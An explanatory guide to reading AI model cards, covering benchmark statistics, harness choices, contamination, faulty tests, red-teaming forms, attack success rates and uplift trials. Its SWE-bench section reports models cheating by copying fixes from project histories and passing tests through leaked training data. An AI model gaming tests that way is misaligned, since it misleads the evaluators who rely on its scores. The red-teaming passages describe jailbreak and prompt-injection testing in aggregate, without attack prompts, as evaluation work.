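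The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a score. A tester can report how often a single attempt succeeds, or count a task as solved if any of several attempts works. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse-engineering software. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on only 70% of single attempts could therefore reach 99.2% in four. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can see whether an attack worked and try again, but less so to a novice in a laboratory, who may not know which of four answers is right.

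The grader can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model. Rejecting unusual but correct answers lowers the score, and accepting incomplete ones raises it. The card should identify the grader and state whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If a model did the grading, the card should also report how often its grades matched those of human graders.

Finally, the tester averages the results. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a test's 90 easy questions and 20% of its 10 hard ones. The average over all questions is 83%, but the average of the two categories is 55%. If the hard questions are the dangerous ones, neither average is as useful as the 20%. A card should give the results by category and make clear whether the headline number is the average of several runs or the best of them.

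### How much of a score is luck

A test contains only a sample of the questions it could have contained, so a model can do well or badly by luck. The usual measure of this is the standard error of a proportion:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. In about 95% of tests, the measured score falls within roughly two standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited number of similar questions.

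*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private 33-question test about biological weapons that appears in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. If the model scored 75%, the standard error would be √(0.75 × 0.25/33), or about 7.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin would be about 15 points. The result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 60% to 90%. A test ten times as long would have a margin of about 5 points. Running the same 33 questions many times would help much less, because it would average out variation in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the test included.

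Agent tests often have even smaller samples. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps. According to the news site The Decoder, the model starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint later completed it in 6 of 10.

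The success rate doubled, but the evidence for an improvement is weak:

- For 3 of 10, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 14.5 points.
- For 6 of 10, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 15.5 points.
- For the difference between them, it is the square root of the sum of the two squares, or about 21 points.

The 95% margin of error on the 30-point gap is therefore about 42 points either way, so the newer checkpoint could be much better or slightly worse. The formula is only approximate for such small samples, but an exact calculation gives a similar result. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

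Other results make it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting the steps completed gives more information than counting full successes. The early Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Small samples can't show that two models are equally capable either. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, one fewer than Mythos Preview. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. Neither result was enough on its own to show that the models were close, although GPT-5.5 also did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

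The formula is misleading when a model fails every run. For 0 successes in 10 runs, it gives a standard error of zero, which implies there is no uncertainty. But a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten runs in a row about 5% of the time. A success rate of one in four is high for a dangerous ability, so ten failures provide little reassurance.

When two models take the same questions, testers can reduce the uncertainty by comparing them question by question, since a hard question tends to be hard for both. A reader who has only the two totals can't do this. Many cards don't give a margin of error. Of the three that Reed and colleagues examined, only Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled confidence intervals for its results on the Virology Capabilities Test. The standard error also reflects only random variation, not problems such as a bad harness, faulty questions or answers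 in the model's training data.

### Two scores that depended on the method

OpenAI's card for o3 reported results on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model chooses a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so a reader could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

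The harder form leaves more room for scores to differ because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. For example, a model that judges each of four statements correctly 90% of the time will get all four right only 66% of the time. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have been saturated, which would have hidden the improvement. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain all of the change.

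The choice of form also affects comparisons with people. The human experts took the harder form, so comparing their score with a model's 59% on the easier form exaggerates the model's lead. OpenAI could have warned readers about this in the o3 card, where it explained how it had changed another biology test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more extreme case. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

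| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and compress long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Changing the harness made more difference than changing the amount of reasoning. It also lowered the cost of the test, from $26,000 for the 62.7% result to about $19,000 for the 99.9% result.

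Both numbers are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own tools. The standard result is the right one for ranking models, but the adapter result deserves more weight from someone worried about what the model can do, since OpenAI's customers may have the same features.

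It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

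### Saturation

A test is probably saturated if several recent models get almost the same score near its maximum, or if a new model barely improves on an old one that was already doing well. The Decoder reports that every current frontier model has fully solved AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. Another perfect score on them would therefore not show which model is better at hacking. Evaluators also can't use a saturated test of a dangerous ability to rule out the danger.

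The practical maximum can be well below 100%. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models released by March 2026 and found the top five within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The test has 500 problems, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the order of those five models could easily be due to chance.

Developers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the replacement may not last long either. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, list five popular benchmarks that had successors within two years and note that the successors are already approaching saturation. Each replacement also interrupts the series of scores that readers would use to track progress.

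### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to tell a model's limits from a test's defects. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model is given the request and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

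*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that required details missing from the description. In one case, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

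The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full test. If a model couldn't pass any of those 82, its score couldn't exceed 84%, so the best models may have been closer to the practical maximum than they appeared. The true number of faulty problems could be higher, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, which was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too lenient.

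A score above the practical maximum can be a sign of contamination, meaning that the model saw the questions or answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required an option that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the option from a later release of the software.

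OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to draw out any memorized material. All three could reproduce parts of the original problem or its solution. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced exact details when given only the problem's ID. This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the material, but not how much that exposure raised their scores.

Readers of a card can't run such a test, but they can look for warning signs. The risk is highest when the questions were public before the model's training ended and the developer describes no check for leaks. A score that drops sharply on a held-back set of similar questions is stronger evidence of a leak. Keeping questions private reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because training tasks can closely resemble test tasks without being copies, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

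Faulty questions are harder to spot from outside. One hint is that strong models all stop improving at the same score, well below 100%, particularly if they fail the same questions. Readers can also look for an independent audit or a corrected edition, because even a new and widely recommended test can have serious faults.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it had retracted that advice by July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. The company's automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass.

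The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models could never pass the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI found to be broken, the score couldn't have gone much above 70%, so they must have passed some of them. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes. Some models also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that models were copying fixes from the projects' histories.

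Safety tests may have more faults than coding tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks, and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks. Many safety tests rely on another model to grade complicated answers, which makes grading errors more likely.

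These percentages are rough because the automated auditor makes mistakes too. When Wang and colleagues compared its findings on one coding benchmark with repairs that the benchmark's maintainers had proposed, 58% matched closely and 71% matched at least partly. Some of the unmatched findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed. Even so, removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

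### Selective choice of benchmarks

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. OpenAI published two scores for Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, which according to Willison were 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. If it had published only one, readers would have thought either that the model had mastered the skill or that it had a long way to go, depending on which score they saw.

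The clearest sign of selection is a test from the previous card that has been dropped without explanation. Dropping a test can be reasonable, as OpenAI's published audit of SWE-bench Verified shows, but the developer should give the reason. The comparison columns are also worth checking. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which companies compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, or tried several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. Another warning sign is a test of dangerous knowledge run only with safeguards on.

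Outside results would make selection easier to detect, but they are scarce. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. They also compared 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of them. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for the size of the test.

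### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should report about a benchmark, so that outsiders can judge the result. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance to a threat:** what danger the test relates to, what result would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
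- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the scoring works, and how reliable the graders are.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the methods used to bring out the model's ability.
- **Performance:** the average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** who the human participants were and how they performed, or why there were none and what comparison replaces them.
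- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, expectations for future models, the time available to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

The standard assesses how a test is reported, not how good it is. A developer could meet most of the criteria by thoroughly describing a poor benchmark, though readers could at least tell from the description that it was poor.

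Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed available, so many others would probably have done worse. Results varied even within OpenAI's card, which at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

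The developers could improve their reporting by adopting each other's practices. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

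There were seven criteria that none of the three cards met, and Reed and colleagues highlight three of them. First, no developer printed a sample question, so readers can't tell whether the 33-question weapons test required the model to recall facts or plan a complicated process. Second, no developer fully described its elicitation, so a low score might reflect a lack of effort by the testers. Third, no developer said what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't say how it would combine them.

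The comparison has limits. The three people who wrote it had all helped write STREAM, and applying the criteria took some judgement, although they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They left out red-teaming and uplift studies. Their findings describe practice in early 2025, and they believe reporting has become more detailed over time.

### Undisclosed test settings

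Reuel and colleagues studied reporting on a much larger scale. Their Evaluation Cards project, which is separate from EvalCards, collects published benchmark results and flags missing information. In the 2026 paper, they found that 96.5% of 50,461 results lacked at least one setting needed to run the test again. The settings most often missing were the maximum length of the model's answer (95.6%) and the temperature (93.9%), which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.

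Both settings can change a score. A short limit may cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer, and a high temperature makes results vary more from run to run. None of the agent benchmark results came with the required description of the agent's plan and limits.

Developers disclosed less than outside testers. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, outside testers gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave none. These pairs are a small part of the collection, but the comparison is fair because the models and benchmarks were the same.

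In November 2026, 78% of the results on the EvalEval Coalition's live website, *Evaluation Cards*, were missing at least one setting. The drop from the earlier figure isn't clear evidence of better reporting, because the collection had grown to 134,652 results and the new ones may have come from better-documented sources. Outsiders had produced 92% of the results, so the overall figure is a poor guide to what developers put in their cards.

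### Why developers withhold details, and what they could publish instead

Developers have good reasons to leave some details out of model cards. A detailed question about making a pathogen more dangerous could help an attacker, and so could a description of the best way to get an answer from the model. Published questions are also more likely to end up in future models' training data, and elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. Other omissions probably come from haste, since several teams often test a model under intense time pressure before its release.

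None of these reasons justifies leaving out the number of questions or the margin of error, which wouldn't help an attacker. For the more sensitive details, Reed and colleagues suggest partial disclosure. A developer can publish one question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of biological threats. Publishing one question carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test, and still shows readers what kind of knowledge the test requires. But readers can't tell from it whether the other questions are equally difficult or free of faults.

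A developer can give the full details of its elicitation to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement that the work followed good practice. STREAM accepts such a statement in place of the sensitive details. Readers must then trust the reviewer's competence and independence, so the statement should specify what the reviewer saw and checked.

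Developers can also publish in advance which results would make them more worried about a model. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may want to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule, so they propose an indicative set of results that developers can revise as they learn more.

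## Reading red-teaming results

Red-teaming results depend so much on who did the probing that it helps to find out what the testers did before looking at any numbers. Most exercises in model cards take one of four forms.

### Forms of red-teaming

In open exploration, a developer asks outside experts to probe the model for problems in their own fields, without a fixed list of tasks. The experts report cases and opinions. This often tests the model's ability and its safeguards together. A dangerous answer shows that the model can produce it and that no safeguard stopped it, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered without the safeguards.

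Structured probing keeps testers to one domain and usually gives them specific goals. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) mentions an exercise in which Google had experts judge whether two Gemini products could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This mainly tested ability, because the experts were judging accuracy. Anthropic's contractors, by contrast, attacked Claude Fable 5.1 to test its cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. Another, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some with software, and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

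An automated attacker is a program, usually itself a language model, that sends a request, reads the response and tries again. Anthropic's internal attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target model. Each task has a concrete goal, and software checks whether the attacker achieved it. Anthropic ran this test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Automated attackers mostly test safeguards. They are good for measuring how often attacks succeed because testers can run them many times under the same conditions, but they may miss an approach that a person would think of.

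In a bug bounty, a developer pays people who find a way past its safeguards. OpenAI opened one for GPT-5.5 that accepted universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many forbidden tasks. According to Mowshowitz, researchers could take part by invitation or application. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic lists its bounty with classifiers and access controls as protections against biological and chemical misuse. This is sensible because a bounty helps a developer find failures to repair but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. People who try and give up rarely report it, so a bounty with no winners may mean that the safeguards are strong or that few people tried.

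### From examples to counts

OpenAI's GPT-4 card of March 2023 shows how a developer presented open exploration before reporting rates became common. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They tried early versions of the model and versions with some safeguards, and OpenAI adjusted what it tested as they reported problems.

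OpenAI presented the findings mostly as examples. It printed prompts with answers from an early version of the model, which typically complied, and from the released version, which typically refused. On weapons, it summarised in prose the experts' view that the model could shorten research by producing public information that was hard to find, but that its answers were often vague or wrong. OpenAI also published some rates, including an 82% drop from GPT-3.5 in how often the model answered forbidden requests, but these didn't come from the experts' open-ended work.

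The examples made the failures easy to understand and proved they could happen, but didn't show how often they happened, how long the experts had needed to find them, or how many similar attempts had failed. OpenAI had also chosen which examples to print. It acknowledged a bias in its choice of experts, who tended to come from English-speaking Western countries and to have ties to universities or the AI industry.

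By 2025, developers were also reporting how much effort went into red-teaming. OpenAI's GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, or about 12 hours each, according to the news site VentureBeat. In June 2026, Anthropic said that external researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip. In the preview edition of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that human experts and external testers had also looked for gaps.

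These hours all measure effort, but they aren't interchangeable. Twelve hours from each of 400 people should reveal a wide range of problems, but a small team that spends weeks on one goal better approximates a determined attacker. Hours of computing are weak evidence of what an ingenious person could find. Effort is most informative when reported with the number of failures it uncovered, because readers can then estimate how much effort it takes to find one.

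Some developers still publish neither a rate nor a count for important tests. VentureBeat found that Google's Gemini 3 card described the model as more resistant to attack than earlier models but gave no absolute success rates. In the overview of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI similarly calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Relative claims like these don't show how often attacks still succeed. An attack's success rate halves whether it falls from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%, but a model at 20% is much easier to break than one at 0.2%.

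### Attack success rate and its denominator

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden output, for a stated number of tries. The denominator can count messages, conversations, tasks or whole campaigns, and the rate means something different in each case.

The Fable 5.1 card shows how the impression a success rate gives can depend on which queries are counted. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The attacker obtained useful information for two dual-use queries and no harmful ones, so it succeeded on 1% of all queries, 2% of dual-use queries and 0% of harmful queries. These are rates per query, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the attacker made at each one.

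The choice of attacks affects the average too. On its evaluations page, OpenAI describes a jailbreak test that scores a model only against the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt. If a tester tries 100 techniques on a prompt and five work, the model has resisted 95% of all the techniques but only 50% of the ten most effective. The stricter score is more relevant when the attacker knows which techniques work best.

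When a developer reports the share of attacks that a model resisted, converting it to the share that succeeded can make differences between models clearer. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% on OpenAI's test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, so the share of attacks that succeeded went from 0.2% to 3.7%, a roughly eighteenfold rise. Mowshowitz thought that 99.8% was too high for the test to be realistic, and complained that OpenAI didn't describe what it was measuring.

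### How a small rate grows over repeated tries

If an attack has a 2% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and about an 87% chance in 100 tries (1 − 0.98^100). A success rate that sounds negligible for one attempt may therefore offer little protection against someone who can automate the attack.

Real tries aren't independent, though. A tester might report an average success rate of 2% across 100 tasks. If the attack has a 2% chance of working on each try at every task, an attacker who tries each task 100 times will succeed at least once on about 87 of them. But the same average could come from two tasks on which the attack always works and 98 on which it never does, and then the attacker will succeed on only two tasks, however many times they try.

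Results for Claude Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on a Gray Swan test for three different numbers of attempts. The last column shows the rate we would expect from the single-attempt result if the attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
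| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100. A likely reason is that some attacks or scenarios are much harder than others, so the easy ones succeed early and the rest keep failing. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and do better on later tries. A reader who has only the single-attempt rate can use the formula as a rough warning, but a measured curve is much better evidence.

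An attack success rate of 1% can still matter for a model that reads a lot of untrusted material. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate, for attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. The test used an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques, so the result is more informative than a 1% rate against a fixed list of old attacks.

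### What zero successes can rule out

If testers make 100 independent attempts and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. With a true rate of p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is 2.95%. At any higher rate, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

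If the true success rate were as high as the 3% limit, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, testers would need to make 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are representative of the ones users will meet, up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. The same calculation for 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts gives a limit of roughly 0.04%, but that is far too optimistic because many of the prompts probably pursued the same goals in similar ways, which leaves fewer than 6,700 independent attempts.

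The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. If someone invents a new method, the test results can't put an upper limit on its success rate, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

### What to check before comparing two cards

Two red-teaming success rates are comparable only if the tests were similar in several respects, including the number of attempts. The Decoder reports that in a general prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If another model's card listed a 2.0% rate for a single attempt, that model's rate over 15 independent attempts would be about 26%, so it would be much less protected than Opus 5 despite the matching figure.

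The attackers' skill and time matter at least as much. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker on a range of strategies, including real attacks from its public competitions. The academic test on OpenAI's evaluations page uses common attacks from published research, which developers can study and train against. Good results against familiar attacks are necessary but are weak evidence of how a model would fare against an expert with a new attack.

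Readers also need to know which safeguards were active. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of a model using tools, 96% of prompt injections failed, and 99.4% failed with additional safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 4% to 0.6%, a nearly sevenfold difference for the same model. The Claude Opus 5.5 card reports that the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the result raises concern about the model but doesn't estimate what an ordinary user could obtain. Safeguards may also differ between users of the same product, since OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk.

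The number of successful attacks in a red-teaming result can fall from eleven to zero depending on how success is defined. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards, across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one involved work its policy permits. Of the other ten, six didn't lead to a working exploit. The remaining four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model, so Anthropic concluded that the testers had obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It also said it would expect weaker models to produce comparable results unaided, though this is a prediction rather than a measured comparison.

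Anthropic's reading is reasonable for judging what Fable 5.1 will do by itself. But a real attacker can also use two models, so someone interested in the outcome might count four successes. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough detail for readers to make their own count.

The phrase "no critical-severity jailbreak" also needs careful reading, because it doesn't rule out a method that gives a skilled attacker serious help with one task. Anthropic rates jailbreaks on how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Its example of a critical jailbreak is severe on all four criteria.

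Finally, a rate may describe the model before or after the developer fixed the failures. OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, addresses them and tests again. For Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. Rerunning an old attack shows only whether that attack still works, but a new round may find variations. A fix may also be incomplete. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and thezvi describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

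### Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI published cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra in September 2026, and both companies reported testing against cyber jailbreaks. *Path to Astra*, an article that accompanied OpenAI's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's attacker obtained useful information from Fable 5.1 on 2 of 200 queries. These results don't show that Astra is more than eight times as easy to break, even though they could be read as failure rates of 8.5% and 1%.

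| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Useful information on 2 of 200 queries | Refusal of 91.5% of requests |
| Attacker | Gray Swan's automated attacker | OpenAI's own set of jailbreak evaluations |
| What failure means | The attacker got useful information | The model didn't refuse |
| Safeguards | Those Anthropic built around the public model | OpenAI presents the result as a gain in the model's own refusals |
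| Mix of requests | Half harmful, half dual-use | Requests for disallowed cyber assistance |

Almost every row gives a reason not to compare the two rates. If Astra failed to refuse but gave a useless answer, that would count against it in OpenAI's test but not in Gray Swan's. OpenAI also has classifiers that might block some of the requests Astra accepts. Gray Swan's attacker may have produced stronger or weaker attacks than those in OpenAI's set. The two results therefore don't show which product is safer.

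OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful because it used the same set for both models. Failures fell from 41% to 8.5%. After Anthropic removed two tasks from its internal attacker test, added seven and upgraded one of its graders, it likewise reran three older models on the new version before comparing them with Fable 5.1.

Comparing developers likewise requires one tester to run the same attacks on both companies' models. Gray Swan did this in its test of Opus 4.5, where some competing models had attack success rates as high as 92%. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests, including jailbreak tests, on the other's public models. Such comparisons are much fairer, but the tester's independence still matters. A company may have trained its model against attacks resembling its own tests.

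How often the safeguards block harmless requests also matters, since a system that refuses everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said that the safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports that the new version blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. If the claim about robustness is right, that is an improvement for users that an attack success rate alone would not show.

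### The objection that red-teaming is anecdotal

Critics say that red-teaming produces anecdotes and can't show that a model is free of a given failure. Vaccaro and colleagues object that many exercises are conducted in private and published only as short summaries, with too little detail about the method for anyone to reproduce them. They also argue that testers usually stop once the model produces harmful content, without checking whether anyone could use it. Reports rarely compare the result with what people could do without the model.

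Much of this describes the GPT-4 card fairly, but it applies less well to the newest cyber tests. Trajectory Labs' tasks required a working exploit, and Anthropic's internal attacker succeeds only if software confirms that it reached its goal, so alarming text alone isn't enough in either test. In biology, no responsible tester can check an answer by making the weapon, so developers still depend heavily on expert opinion. Outsiders who wanted to repeat even the cyber tests would need the tasks and the attackers, which a card doesn't supply.

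Red-teaming can't prove the absence of a failure. More attempts can lower the plausible failure rate for attacks like those in the test, but they can't cover methods that nobody tried. Anthropic accepts this in the Fable 5.1 card, writing that it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. A developer that used a clean red-teaming report as its main evidence of safety would be making a mistake.

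But the same limit applies to benchmarks, and red-teaming can find failures that a fixed test's designers didn't anticipate. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's fixed test of cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs tested the same safeguards and still found four ways to reach a working exploit with a second model's help. Whether or not these count as failures of Fable 5.1, Anthropic learned something about its policy from them that it could not have learned from a perfect score on the fixed test.

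If an expert gets a model to give dangerous help even once, and others can reproduce it, the claim that the safeguards prevent such help is false. A single test in which the safeguards hold isn't enough to show that the claim is true. The importance of a failure still depends on how hard it was to find and how much it would help an attacker.

Developers can then turn what human red-teamers find into repeatable tests. OpenAI's evaluations page includes a set of jailbreak prompts from human red-teaming. Running that fixed set on each new model can show whether an old problem has returned, but developers still need people or adaptive programs to look for new ones.

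## Reading uplift studies

Red-teaming reports rarely show what the testers could have done without the model. Uplift studies compare what people can do with and without the model, and their value depends on how fair that comparison is.

### How a controlled trial works

The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models helped novices with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. As a precaution, the researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

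The choice of participants determines whom the result applies to. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They are reasonable stand-ins for educated beginners but not for trained scientists.

An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet. With random assignment, talent and patience differ between the groups only by chance, and a margin of error allows for that. If people had chosen their own group, the keenest AI users might also have been the best students, making it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of ability.

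The groups should differ only in their access to the model. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI and could use search engines, online textbooks and videos. One group could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The researchers blocked the other group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. In its account of its own trials, Anthropic says it chose this baseline because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. A control group without normal internet access would make any model look more useful than it is.

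Both groups had the same tasks and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on them. The instructions gave a goal for each task but no method. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could try each task as often as they liked.

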